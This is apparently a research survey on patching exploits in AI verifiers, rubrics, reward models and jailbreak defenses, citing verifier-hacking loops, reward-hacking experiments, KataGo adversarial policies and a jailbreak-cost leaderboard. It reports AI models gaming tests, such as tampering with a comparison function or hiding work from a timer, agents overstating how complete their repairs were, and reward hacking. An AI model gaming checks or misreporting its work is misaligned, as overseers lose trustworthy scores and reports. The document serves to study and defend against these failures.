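The loop includes a solver because a hacker and a fixer alone could reduce attack success to zero by making the task impossible. KernelBench tested this by accident, because the researchers saved time by using a stored reference solution instead of an AI solver. The reference never used the standard method for loading custom graphics code, although the task instructions demonstrate it. When fixers blocked that method along with the exploits, the reference still passed, so the loop accepted the patches. As a result, the raw final verifier rejected every honest solution as well as every held-out attack.

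The loop nearly corrected itself at round 11, when a fixer tested the imported patches on its own solution, saw that solution fail and narrowed the check responsible. Acceptance of Gemini's honest solutions rose to 94%, but only 22% of solutions passed for Opus 4.7, which tends to write its programs in a different style. The next imports from the shared pool then overwrote the narrowed check with the stricter version, because the fixers on other tasks had not run the same test.

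After the run, the researchers showed the fixer one honest program that the verifier had rejected and asked for the smallest change that would let it pass. The fixer loosened two checks. Honest success rose to 98% for Gemini and 92% for Opus, and attack success stayed at zero.

The loop on Terminal-Bench included an AI solver from the start, but the success rate of honest solvers still fell. A patch is kept if the solver finds one way to pass, even if the patch rules out others. On a task about debugging a logistic regression, the fixer added a test that compared the program's calculations with a reference. The test blocked programs that only appeared to complete the task, but it also rejected honest solutions that made a reasonable change to the formula.

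Overly strict verifiers distort scores even when nobody is cheating. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in the instructions, tests or environments of 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. After repairs, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 percentage points.

The same problem affects automatic repair of ordinary software. *RvB* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts a defense as real only if the repaired service still runs.

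### Stronger checks on each patch

Zeng and colleagues replaced the single honest attempt with three checks. First, a reviewing model checks for patches that weaken the tests or change what the task demands. The loop then replays a stored collection of honest solutions, all of which must still pass. Finally, a new solver attempts the task from the instructions alone, without seeing the verifier or the reference. If it succeeds, its solution joins the collection and must also pass after later patches.

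In one task, a model had to build a command-line tool for classifying images. All 11 stored solutions still passed with the fixer's patch in place. The new solver's program was slightly different and failed because it used a file that the patch no longer copied to the verifier. The loop rejected the patch, and the fixer added the missing file while keeping its defense.

With all three checks, Claude Opus 5's honest solve rate on the 102 Terminal-Bench tasks fell from 93% before the loop to 91% after it. Without any of the checks, it fell to 71%. Opus 5 with access to the source broke the unchecked verifiers in 58% of attempts and the checked ones in 63%, so a team that tracked only attack success would have chosen the unchecked verifiers, even though they reject far more honest work.

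### Attacking the repaired version

Collecting many exploits first and fixing them all at once takes less work than running the full loop, which attacks each new version in turn. Zeng and colleagues gathered up to 15 successful attacks per task against the same unpatched verifier, then made a single repair. The table compares the results of the two methods for Opus 5.

| Method | Honest attempts | Attacks without hints | Attacks with the source |
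|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier moved, no patches | 94% | 30% | 96% |
| One repair, with checks | 94% | 25% | 83% |
| One repair, without checks | 83% | 19% | 73% |
| Full loop, up to 15 rounds | 91% | 12% | 63% |

Part of the difference may come from effort, since the full loop cost about \$153 in model fees and the single repair about \$25. But a single repair can also leave a weakness in place. In one task, the verifier for a bug in an astronomy library relied on a comparison function that a submitted program could tamper with. The single repair added new tests but kept the function. In the full loop, the hacker attacked the function and then its replacement, and the fixer eventually wrote the comparison into the tests. Opus 5 with the source later beat the single repair in all three attempts and the loop's version in none.

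Those 15 rounds also show how much the choice of attacker affects when patching seems to be finished. Without hints or source code, Opus 5 succeeded in 30% of attempts at the start, 18% after two rounds, 13% after five and 12% after fifteen, so patching seemed to have almost no effect after round 5. With the source code, its success rate kept falling, from 73% at round 5 to 67% at round 10 and 63% at round 15. The later patches were still closing exploits, but not ones the attacker would have found without the source code.

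Giving the weak hacker the source also helps the loop defend against a strong attacker. When Zeng and colleagues denied the hacker that access, Opus 5, attacking without the source, succeeded in 26% of attempts, about twice as often as after the full loop. But even with the source, the hacker missed some attacks. On one KernelBench task, the loop made five repairs that each passed every check. The hacker then failed three times, and the loop stopped with the label "robust". Opus 5 still found an attack that moved the work to a part of the computer the timer did not measure.

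Success per attempt and success per task can also lead to different conclusions here. After the full loop on Terminal-Bench, Opus 5 without hints succeeded in 12% of attempts but broke 18% of tasks at least once in three tries. The gap would probably widen with more tries, and a training run may involve thousands.

### Tasks that no verifier can fix

Patching the tests cannot help with tasks like the file-overwriting one, where cheating and honest work leave the same traces. Isolation has limits too. KernelBench must run a submitted program to time it, so the verifier cannot avoid contact with the attacker's code. Zeng and colleagues moved the timing into a separate process, which stopped most attacks by models without access to the source code.

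When repeated patches to a task fail, the designers may need to change the test environment or remove the task. Terminal-Bench removed eight tasks in version 4.0 of its collection, two of them because solutions had become public. Better tests would not have helped with those two, since a copied solution can be correct.

The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have made parts of the loop routine. For version 3.0, reviewers ran an honest agent, a reference solution and a cheating agent on each task, and the verifier runs in its own container. The system also stores what each agent produced, so the maintainers can rescore old work after repairing a verifier. Since version 4.0, a change to the middle digit of the version number has meant that someone fixed an exploit or an overly strict test and that all earlier results need rescoring.

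## Choosing what a patch removes

In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, Stuart Armstrong responds to the nearest unblocked strategy problem with the example of a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase while rushing through its job. Its designers forbid it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one, and they forbid that too. Armstrong suggests giving the robot the whole series of patches and having it work out what they have in common, presumably that it should not break vases.

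The designers can choose what a patch targets. An *instance patch* blocks one exploit, such as breaking white vases. A *class patch* blocks every exploit that works the same way, in this case breaking any vase. A *cause patch* changes whatever made the exploits possible or worthwhile. If the robot knocks things over because it gets more reward for finishing quickly and no penalty for damage, adding a penalty for damage would be a cause patch.

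### Learning the class from examples

Armstrong hopes that the idea extends well beyond vases. Suppose the patches forbid an AI to break vases, vacuum the cat, use bleach on paintings or obey drunk people. Ideally it would infer that it should not imprison small children either, although no patch mentions children. He leaves open whether any set of examples is rich enough for that, and whether the AI might learn to manipulate the people instead.

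Armstrong sets out the underlying model in *Emergency learning*. An AI has to put a strawberry on a plate, and a human presses a reward button when satisfied. A very capable AI could get the same reward by seizing the button. If it were given a list of forbidden behaviors, it could still use the nearest unblocked strategy. He treats this as *overfitting*, or learning the examples too literally to handle new cases. A program trained on photos of cats can recognize a cat unlike any it has seen, and an AI might similarly learn to recognize forbidden behavior that isn't on the list.

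In the model, every possible behavior is a point in a space with many dimensions, one for each way behaviors can differ. The good behaviors fill a compact region. The bad examples are too sparse to surround that region tightly, but a learner can often fill in such gaps. The harder problem is that the examples vary in only a few dimensions, because the designers could imagine only a few kinds of failure. Armstrong compares this to training a program only on black cats and then showing it a white one.

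A simple linear rule shows why this matters. Suppose the learner gives each behavior $x$ a score $w \cdot x$ and forbids those that score above some threshold. Let $v$ be a direction in which every example $x_i$ measures zero, so that $v \cdot x_i = 0$. Then

$$(w + v) \cdot x_i = w \cdot x_i$$

for every example. The rules $w$ and $w + v$ agree on all the evidence, but they can disagree about any behavior that extends in the direction $v$. If the examples span 3 dimensions out of 20, the other 17 are unconstrained, and more examples of the same kind don't help. A sixth color of vase gives the robot no information about windows, while a single example with a window would.

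When several rules fit the data, the learner's inductive biases determine which one it learns. One commenter on Armstrong's post argued that neural networks tend to favor simple rules, and that "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colors. Another replied that the simplest rule can be wrong. If people give reward by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" fits the data and is simpler than any description of what those people want.

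Yudkowsky makes a related objection in the Arbital entry. Humans have a single word for "poisonous", but the set of poisonous molecules has a very complicated shape. People expect a few examples to be enough because they already have the concept. An AI without it would need examples covering every relevant dimension, and Yudkowsky doubts that people could supply them. The disagreement therefore depends partly on what the system has learned beforehand. A language model trained on a great deal of human writing has already partly learned the concepts "vase" and "poisonous", so it may need far fewer examples than a system that starts from nothing.

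Even a learner with the right concept may not know how to extend it to new situations. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong gives the example of the everyday idea of temperature, which has at least two legitimate extensions, the physicist's definition and the study of how hot things feel. More examples of warm and cold days would not show which one somebody meant. Armstrong had already recommended using his method to stop an AI from taking extreme actions, not to guide it through unusual situations. In a later comment under the post on learning patches, its author, apparently Armstrong, said he no longer really agreed with the post.

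### One example of each jailbreak

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested something close to Armstrong's proposal on jailbreaks. The study used six published types of attack and three language models, each guarded by a safety classifier that read incoming requests. The defender saw one successful jailbreak of each type. A language model then made 1,000 attempts per type to imitate it with various harmful requests. The researchers trained the classifier on these imitations and on harmless requests.

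On average, attack success fell by 99.6% for new attacks of the same type and by 93.6% for variants the classifier had never seen, such as attacks that disguised the request differently. Refusals of harmless requests hardly rose. Much of the improvement came from the imitations. When the researchers trained the classifier on the original examples alone, 12% of attacks of both kinds combined still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when they included all the imitations.

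Another defense started from the same material but turned it into text patterns to search for. After one example, it also cut the success of same-type attacks more than 15-fold, but it did considerably worse than the classifier on the variants. A defender can therefore build something close to an instance patch or something close to a class patch from the same evidence.

The test was easier than real defense because Peng and colleagues fixed the variants in advance, so no attacker searched the new classifier for weak points. They warn that attackers who know how the method works might design attacks around it. The method also depends on somebody noticing the first successful attack, which is too late if a single answer can cause serious harm. Mrinank Sharma, one of the researchers, later worked on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which learn from examples generated from written rules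 and so don't need a successful attack to start from.

### Right weakness, wrong boundary

A patch can address the right weakness and still cover too little of it. The Java library plexus-utils unpacks archives into a folder, and a malicious archive could name a file so that it landed outside it. In 2016 the developers added a check that the file's full path started with the folder's path. The check only compared characters, so if the folder was named "target", for example, it also accepted files headed for a neighboring folder named "target_old". The developers fixed the check in 2025.

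In *P2PATCH*, Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026) use this case to explain why a repair needs testing against attacks that weren't used to build it. In their system, one AI agent writes an exploit for a known vulnerability and another edits the program until that exploit fails. The first agent then looks for a new way to exploit the same weakness in the repaired program. Each exploit that succeeds becomes a test that later patches must pass.

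In 41 of 101 runs (41%), the attacker found another exploit after the patch had blocked the original one. Its success rate did not clearly decline as the patches accumulated. Of the runs that reached each later round of renewed attack, it succeeded in 37% in the second, 53% in the third and 50% in the fourth, although only 15 runs reached the third round and 8 reached the fourth. In four runs it was still finding exploits when the budget ran out. The researchers did not check whether every new exploit differed in substance from the earlier ones, so the share of runs with a distinct new exploit may be lower than 41%.

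The extra rounds made the patches broader. The researchers wrote held-out attacks, all of which the official fixes block. Patches from the full loop blocked an average of 85% of them, compared with 78% for patches written in a single pass. For 40 of the vulnerabilities, the researchers also found attacks that still worked after the official fix. The loop's patches blocked 63% of those, compared with 42% for the single pass. A repair cost about \$2.09 with the loop and \$0.45 without it. All of these runs used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so the figures are weak evidence of how well current models would attack or repair.

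Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) got a much more lopsided result in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, where AI agents attacked and defended five pieces of software whose flaws had no public description or fix. The attacker could read each patch, and the defender could see the attacker's exploits. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code before the attacker responded.

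Many of the attacker's 115 wins may have been against patches that never worked, because the attacker also won if the repair failed to build or broke the software. In separate tests on the same software, seven AI systems averaged a repair score of zero in two of the five environments. The researchers examined only five of the rounds in detail. In one of those, the patch stopped the original exploit, but the attacker read the patch and found a way past it.

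Heldt and colleagues' more informative evidence about narrow patches comes from 524 periods during the defenders' work when the code stayed the same and the original exploit no longer worked. In 92 of them (18%), at least one other exploit did. Stopping the known exploit therefore often left another one open, but 18% is not a failure rate for finished patches, because some of these periods came mid-repair, before the defender had submitted anything.

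### Repairing rubrics

A *rubric* is a list of points that an answer should include and errors that it should avoid, each with a weight. AI developers use rubrics as verifiers for tasks that have no single right answer, such as advice to a patient. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes both the tasks and the rubrics. The same model then writes an exploit, which is an answer that scores as well as possible while being as useless as possible. It also writes an honest answer from the task alone, without seeing the rubric. If the honest answer does not outscore the exploit by 0.20, the system revises the rubric, at most twice before the task enters training. It adds a criterion only if the criterion favors the honest answer over the exploit.

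One rubric about injuries near the collarbone gave credit for mentioning why a missed displacement matters, so an answer could earn the credit without explaining anything. The repaired rubric required answers to state the specific fact that about 30% of dislocations of a certain kind press on structures in the chest.

The system also repaired rubrics during training, when the model being trained found its own exploits. After the first such repair, the attacker found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases (84%), so most of these patches did not exhaust the attacker's exploits. But a rubric can still be useful if it ranks honest work above the exploits, and the repairs did better by that standard.

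The system also repaired a separate set of 2,796 tasks before training. Before repair, the exploit outscored the honest answer by an average of 0.43, and the honest answer scored higher on only 0.1% of tasks. After repair, the exploit's average lead was 0.01, and the honest answer scored higher on 33% of tasks. On the other two-thirds, useless answers still scored at least as well as honest ones. Only 22% of the repaired rubrics put the honest answer ahead by the full margin of 0.20.

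The model trained on these imperfect rubrics still scored higher on a benchmark of medical tasks written by physicians, at 0.533 compared with 0.506 for a version trained without the attacker. Dai and colleagues also turned the exploits into general advice for the model that writes the rubrics, such as never rewarding an answer for merely "discussing" or "mentioning" a topic. That advice is a class patch, because it applies to rubrics that nobody has attacked yet.

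### Nine rounds of retraining a Go program

Even a program that plays Go far better than any human can be exploited, although a class of exploits seems much easier to close in Go because each turn offers a limited number of legal moves and the rules define winning exactly. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker that beat one such program, the freely available KataGo, in 97% of games. The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones that KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe, then captures the group. The attacker otherwise plays so poorly that amateurs can beat it, and they can also learn to defend against this trick.

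The researchers had earlier found an exploit involving passes and closed it with a manual patch, according to their website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. The ring exploit was harder to close because it depended on how KataGo's neural network evaluated positions. In December 2022, KataGo's developer began having a small share of its training games start from positions where the attack was under way. KataGo learned to beat the original attacker. The researchers then trained that attacker further, and it began winning again after moving the ring from the corner of the board to the middle of one side.

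Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried to remove KataGo's vulnerabilities through nine rounds of training. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker until its win rate leveled off, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself, so that it would still play ordinary Go well. Afterwards they trained a new attacker that had never faced the intermediate versions.

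The table shows how the defended programs did. Search is the number of steps KataGo spends looking ahead before each move, and more search makes the program stronger.

| Defense | Attacker | Search per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| Selected positions, to December 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| More positions, to May 2024 | Retrained again | 65,536 | 56% |
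| Nine rounds | Last of the nine | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | New | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | New | 4,096 | 4% |

The final KataGo nearly always beat the eight earlier attackers when it had a reasonable amount of search. A team that tested it only against those attackers would have wrongly concluded that the patching had worked. The new attacker won most games against it at 512 steps, after using less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo.

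All nine attackers in the series and the new one used some form of the ring, but they varied its size, its position and the stones inside it. To a human these differences are slight and make the attack no harder to stop, but KataGo's defenses did not carry over smoothly from one to the next. This is the failure in Armstrong's model. The examples covered some of the ways rings can differ, and the attackers found others.

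The training helped, since the new attacker won only 4% of games at 4,096 steps, while the original attacker had won 97% against the undefended program. Wang and colleagues had suggested that much more training of this kind might make exploiting KataGo require too much computing power to be practical. Tseng and colleagues likewise think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might protect it fully, but producing the attacks was the bottleneck. Across the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defender.

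### Removing the cause

A developer has to identify a cause correctly before removing it. KataGo's developer suspected that the network's design caused the ring problem. KataGo used a *convolutional network*, which combines information from small neighborhoods of the board and might therefore misjudge a large ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a strong Go program with a different design, a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. A retrained attacker beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 search steps. Even the original attacker won 2.5% of games when the new program searched 512 steps. The researchers now suspect that the cause is training a program only against copies of itself.

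Many software vulnerabilities are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it, or uses memory it has already released. Repairing these errors one at a time is hard even for capable models. Heldt and colleagues tested published vulnerabilities, including 20 that involved released memory. Claude Opus 4.7 exploited all 20 but repaired only 11.

Memory-safe languages such as Rust and Java prevent these errors instead. The compiler rejects code that could cause them, or the running program checks each memory access and stops before an invalid one. Google now writes much of its new Android code in Rust, and it reported in November 2025 that memory errors made up less than 20% of Android's vulnerabilities, down from 76% in 2019. The decline took years because older C and C++ code remained in use. Even in Rust, programmers can suspend some of the checks in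 marked sections.

A safer language removes some types of memory error entirely but prevents little else, so attackers can still use other types of flaw. The faulty check in plexus-utils was written in Java, which didn't prevent the flaw because writing a file to the wrong folder is not a memory error. Of the 101 vulnerabilities in the study by Iranmanesh and colleagues, 60 were in Java programs and 41 in C or C++, and the two groups had no type of weakness in common.

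A machine-checked proof can rule out other kinds of error as well. The developer states a property exactly, and a program checks every step of a proof that the software has that property. These proofs have traditionally taken a lot of expert work. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel took about 20 person-years.

Suppose a proof shows that no input up to a set size can make a single-threaded program crash with a memory error. The proof establishes that no exploits remain for those inputs and that kind of crash, which no number of failed attacks could establish. It does not cover larger inputs, a multithreaded version of the program, or wrong answers given without a crash.

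A memory error can be defined exactly in terms of the machine, because each access either falls within the permitted memory or does not. Nobody can state "this model never gives a harmful answer" as exactly, because whether an answer is harmful depends on facts outside the text, such as who is asking and which other answers they combine it with.

Attempts to define a good answer to even one question leave many gaps. Dai and colleagues classified 12,147 exploits of model-written rubrics. In a third of them, the answer said something wrong or unsafe that no criterion penalized. Loose wording accounted for 29%, and in 14% the rubric was wrong, was out of date or insisted on one of several defensible conventions. A proof that an answer met such a rubric would not fix any of these faults.

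Proofs can still cover the system around the model. A developer might prove that every answer passes through a safety classifier before it reaches the user, or that an agent cannot write to the file that stores its score. Both guarantees hold whatever the model outputs, and the second removes an entire way of cheating. The first doesn't guarantee that the classifier judges the answers correctly.

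### Testing which kind of patch it is

Before testing a patch, a team should write down the mechanism the patch is meant to block, rather than the particular attack. Otherwise the team can dismiss every later exploit as a different problem. After writing this down, the team can run four tests, whose results differ by kind of patch.

| Test | Instance patch | Class patch | Cause patch |
|---|---|---|---|
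| Replay the original exploit | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Try held-out variants | Many work | Few or none work | None work |
| Let an attacker study the patch and adapt | A new variant turns up quickly | A new variant may turn up, at greater cost | Only a different mechanism works |
| Remove older patches and replay old exploits | Nearly all work again | Those outside the class work again | Those with the same cause stay blocked |

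Replaying the original exploit only shows whether the patch works at all. Iranmanesh and colleagues count an exploit as blocked only if it ran and had no harmful effect. They record timeouts and failed builds as inconclusive, because a broken test setup can otherwise look like a successful repair. An agent's own report that its patch works is not enough either. In the nonpublic environments that Heldt and colleagues studied, 9 of 12 repairs that agents had reported as complete earned less than full marks.

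The held-out variants should come from somebody who has not seen the patch. One way to choose them, based on Armstrong's model, is to list the features the known exploits share and change those one at a time. If every known jailbreak is in English and asks for a list of steps, the variants should include other languages and other kinds of request. Ten more English requests for steps would mostly test what the patch already covers.

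The attacker also needs a chance to adapt. After nine rounds, KataGo held up well against every earlier attacker, and only attackers given fresh training exposed the remaining variants. A determined attacker may eventually get past a class patch, so the team should record whether that happened and how much time and computing power it took.

Developers can check whether a new patch has removed the cause of earlier exploits by removing the older patches in a test copy of the system. If it has, the old exploits should still fail. Zeng and colleagues in effect ran this test on Terminal-Bench when they moved the verifier into its own container before making any other repairs. Most attempts with known exploits then failed, so sharing a container had caused most of the successes. The rest needed separate repairs.

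## Limiting how hard the optimizer can search

An exploit does no damage if the optimizer never finds it. Limiting the search can therefore make a patching campaign much shorter, because the team has to close only the exploits the optimizer is likely to find. Suppose one exploit appears in 1 of every 100 ordinary answers from a model, and another in 1 of every million. A training process that samples 2,000 answers will almost certainly find the common exploit but has only a 0.2% chance of finding the rare one.

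A weaker search finds fewer exploits, but also fewer good solutions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety research, attributes the appeal of weak optimization to the intuition that exploits take more searching to find than the intended behavior. But it says a general limit on optimization would probably reduce performance too much to be worthwhile. Narrower limits may reduce it less. In *myopic* training, for example, outcomes beyond a set time horizon don't affect the model's updates, so training doesn't reward exploits that take many steps to set up.

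### Stopping while the score is still rising

When no program can check an answer, developers often train against a *reward model*, a separate model that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answers they would prefer. The exploits here are answers that the reward model overrates.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained language models against reward models for 200 steps, on counseling replies and short stories. The reward models' scores kept rising, but on an outside benchmark the counseling model peaked at 3.69 and finished at 3.37, and the story model fell from 58.9 to 54.8. By the end, about 60% of the counseling replies began with "Okay", and almost all the stories contained the word "galactic".

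*Early stopping* means ending training before quality declines. Knowing when to stop is hard because, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, quality may start to fall while the proxy score is still improving. A team therefore needs a separate measure of quality that training never uses.

Without such a measure, a team can assume a limit on how far the proxy differs from the true goal, and stop as soon as further training might do harm under that assumption. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested such a rule in simulated environments. It prevented the decline in every case but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

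Patches can postpone the point at which exploits take over and training should stop. In a second set of runs, Baldo and colleagues had a language model inspect 32 answers every five steps and write penalties for habits that the reward model seemed to favor. With these penalties, the counseling model peaked at 3.92 and finished at 3.80, and the story model peaked at 62.1 and finished at 60.5. The most common habits never fully disappeared, so the list of active penalties tended to grow.

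### Staying close to a reference model

Developers can also penalize a model for moving away from a *reference model*, usually the version from which training started. The usual measure of distance is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. If $\pi(y)$ is the trained model's probability of giving answer $y$, and $\pi_0(y)$ is the reference model's, the divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

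The divergence is zero when the trained model and the reference model behave identically, and large when the trained model often gives answers that the reference model almost never gives. Suppose the reference model produces a certain exploit once in a million answers. A model that always produced it would have a divergence of about 13.8. If the penalty is $\beta$ times the divergence, always using the exploit is better than matching the reference model only if the exploit scores more than $13.8\beta$ above the reference model's average answer.

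This penalty limits how far the model moves but does not steer it away from exploits. In the experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), adding the penalty did not measurably improve true quality at a given distance from the reference model.

How far a model can safely move depends on how much the reward model has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the greatest achievable improvement grows roughly as

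$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and $K$ is the permitted divergence. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, moving further brings no additional benefit and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million roughly doubles the useful distance and raises the possible improvement by only about 40%. The formula fitted their experiments closely, although a large reward model supplied the preferences in place of people.

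The penalty can also fail altogether if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. A model could then raise its average score by very rarely giving a wildly overrated answer, which would hardly change the divergence. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that when errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme ones are common enough, some models can earn unlimited reward while being no more useful than the reference model. They measured reward models that did not appear to have such errors, but warn that future ones might.

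### Choosing from a few samples

*Best-of-n sampling* limits the search without further training. The reference model writes $n$ answers, and the reward model selects the one with the highest score. As $n$ grows, the selected answer is more likely to have a score that overstates its quality. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to an auction, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

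Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, true quality has at most one turning point as $n$ increases. If quality rises and then falls, there is a single best value of $n$. To find it, the team needs a set of answers for which it knows both the reward model's score and the true quality.

Best-of-n sampling also limits how often rare exploits succeed. An answer can be chosen only if it is among the $n$ samples, so its probability of being chosen is at most $n$ times its probability under the reference model. With 16 samples, a one-in-a-million exploit has at most a 16-in-a-million chance of being chosen, however highly it scores.

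### Quantilizers

A *quantilizer* turns this kind of limit into a general method for choosing actions. Jessica Taylor proposed it while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes her results. The designers start with a trusted distribution of actions, such as one that weights each action by how likely a person is to take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$, keeping their relative weights.

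Let $D(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ under the trusted distribution and $Q(a)$ its probability under the quantilizer. Restricting the choice to a fraction $q$ of the distribution can multiply an action's probability by at most $1/q$:

$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}.$$

If $c(a) \ge 0$ is the harm that action $a$ causes, the expected harm therefore satisfies

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \le \frac{1}{q} \sum_a D(a)\,c(a).$$

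The bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. Suppose people doing a certain job make a disastrous choice once in 10,000 decisions, at a cost of \$1 million. Suppose also that this choice scores highest on the proxy, which is the worst case for the quantilizer.

| How the action is chosen | Chance of disaster | Expected harm per decision |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the trusted distribution | 0.01% | \$100 |
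| At random from the top 10% | 0.1% | \$1,000 |
| At random from the top 1% | 1% | \$10,000 |
| Highest score | 100% | \$1,000,000 |

A team using the top 10% can leave very rare exploits unpatched if it can tolerate a tenfold increase in their frequency, but it still has to deal with exploits that are common in the trusted distribution. The protection disappears if $q$ is too small. At $q = 0.01\%$, the top fraction in this example would contain only the disaster.

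Repetition also weakens the protection. Over 1,000 independent decisions, the people in the example have about a 10% chance of causing at least one disaster, while a quantilizer using the top 10% has a 63% chance. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and that their performance depends entirely on which trusted distribution is chosen.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act in, compares quantilizing to picking at random from a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. It leaves open where a trusted distribution should come from. Records of human behavior are an obvious source for familiar tasks, but they may contain no good examples of a task people cannot do.

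Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined when quantilization is worth using. The human examples must mostly avoid harms the proxy doesn't measure. The forum post *when to use quantilization* defends this assumption because teachers may forget to mention some failures but should not overlook mistakes they often make themselves. Carey also shows that the guarantee is useful when the proxy overestimates performance. If the proxy might underestimate performance by any amount, pure imitation has the better guarantee.

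Carey tested quantilizers in three simple simulations with deliberately flawed proxies. In all three, quantilizers achieved better true results than systems that fully optimized the proxy. Compared with plain imitation of the human examples, a quantilizer using the top 1% did much better at controlling a hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two simulations.

### Repairing the reward model between rounds

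*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a language model against a reward model built from people's preferences. In *iterated RLHF*, developers collect new preferences about the latest model's answers, retrain the reward model and then train the language model again. This is much like a patching campaign, because the new preferences can correct the errors that the language model has just learned to exploit.

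Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of this process in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, a language model with 410 million parameters wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters chose between them in place of human judges. A small reward model learned from those choices, and the language model then trained against it for 6,000 steps. The large reward model also scored the results, so the researchers could measure how far the small one overrated them.

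The language model exploited the reward model less over the rounds. In the first round, the judge's scores collapsed below zero once the language model moved far from its starting point. By the fourth round, they stayed positive at similar distances. Most methods gained little after the third round, and every method tested still left some exploitation after the fourth.

The best results came from pooling the preferences from all rounds and restarting the language model from its original version each time. Restarting limits the search because it stops the model from drifting further from the original with each round. When training instead continued from the previous round's model, the language model exploited the reward model again in the second round and never recovered, and its average score from the judge stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four.

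The leveling off does not show that the reward model had no errors left. In every round, the mismatch between the two reward models grew again when the language model moved far from the reference, where the training data offered little guidance. The experiment also used very small models and a simulated judge, so it is weak evidence of how many rounds a current system would need. In their newer experiments, Baldo and colleagues found that retraining the reward model on the habits they had discovered did not prevent further exploitation.

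### How repeated attempts add up

Against an outside attacker, a developer can only make the search slower or more expensive. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

Even a safeguard that stops 99.9% of attempts, so that $p = 0.1\%$, will probably fail against a persistent attacker.

| Number of attempts | Chance of at least one success |
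|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

Real attempts are rarely independent. Nearly identical prompts may all fail for the same reason, and someone who learns from each refusal may raise $p$ over time.

A *rate limit* caps the number of requests an account can make in a given period. If the limit is ten attempts a day, an attacker needs 100 days to make 1,000 attempts with one account, but only one day with 100 accounts. Rate limits therefore work much better if the developer can recognize accounts that belong to the same attacker.

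Banning accounts forces an attacker whose attempts keep failing to get new ones. If the developer bans an account after 20 attempts, each account has about a 2% chance of success, so the attacker needs around 50 accounts on average. Those would cost \$250 at \$5 each, but getting them might be impractical if each one requires a different verified identity. A lower threshold would force the attacker to use more accounts, but it would also ban more honest users whose requests set off false alarms.

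Neither measure reduces $p$ or protects a model that people can download and run on their own computers. Attackers can also switch to another company's model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an announcement by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes a race in which developers try to notice a determined attacker before the attacker finds a weakly protected model.

### The price of a universal jailbreak

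FAR.AI tried to estimate the cost of that search. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models in July 2026, using attacks assembled from 67 techniques, most of them taken from research papers, public code and online forums. Because developers often patch the exact prompts that circulate widely, the researchers adapted the underlying methods instead of copying the prompts.

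The researchers tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer designed. They first tried each attack on a small sample of harmful requests, then ran larger tests on only the promising attacks. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

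| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert design | Average cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about \$58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about \$278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found; over \$14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found; over \$14,200 |

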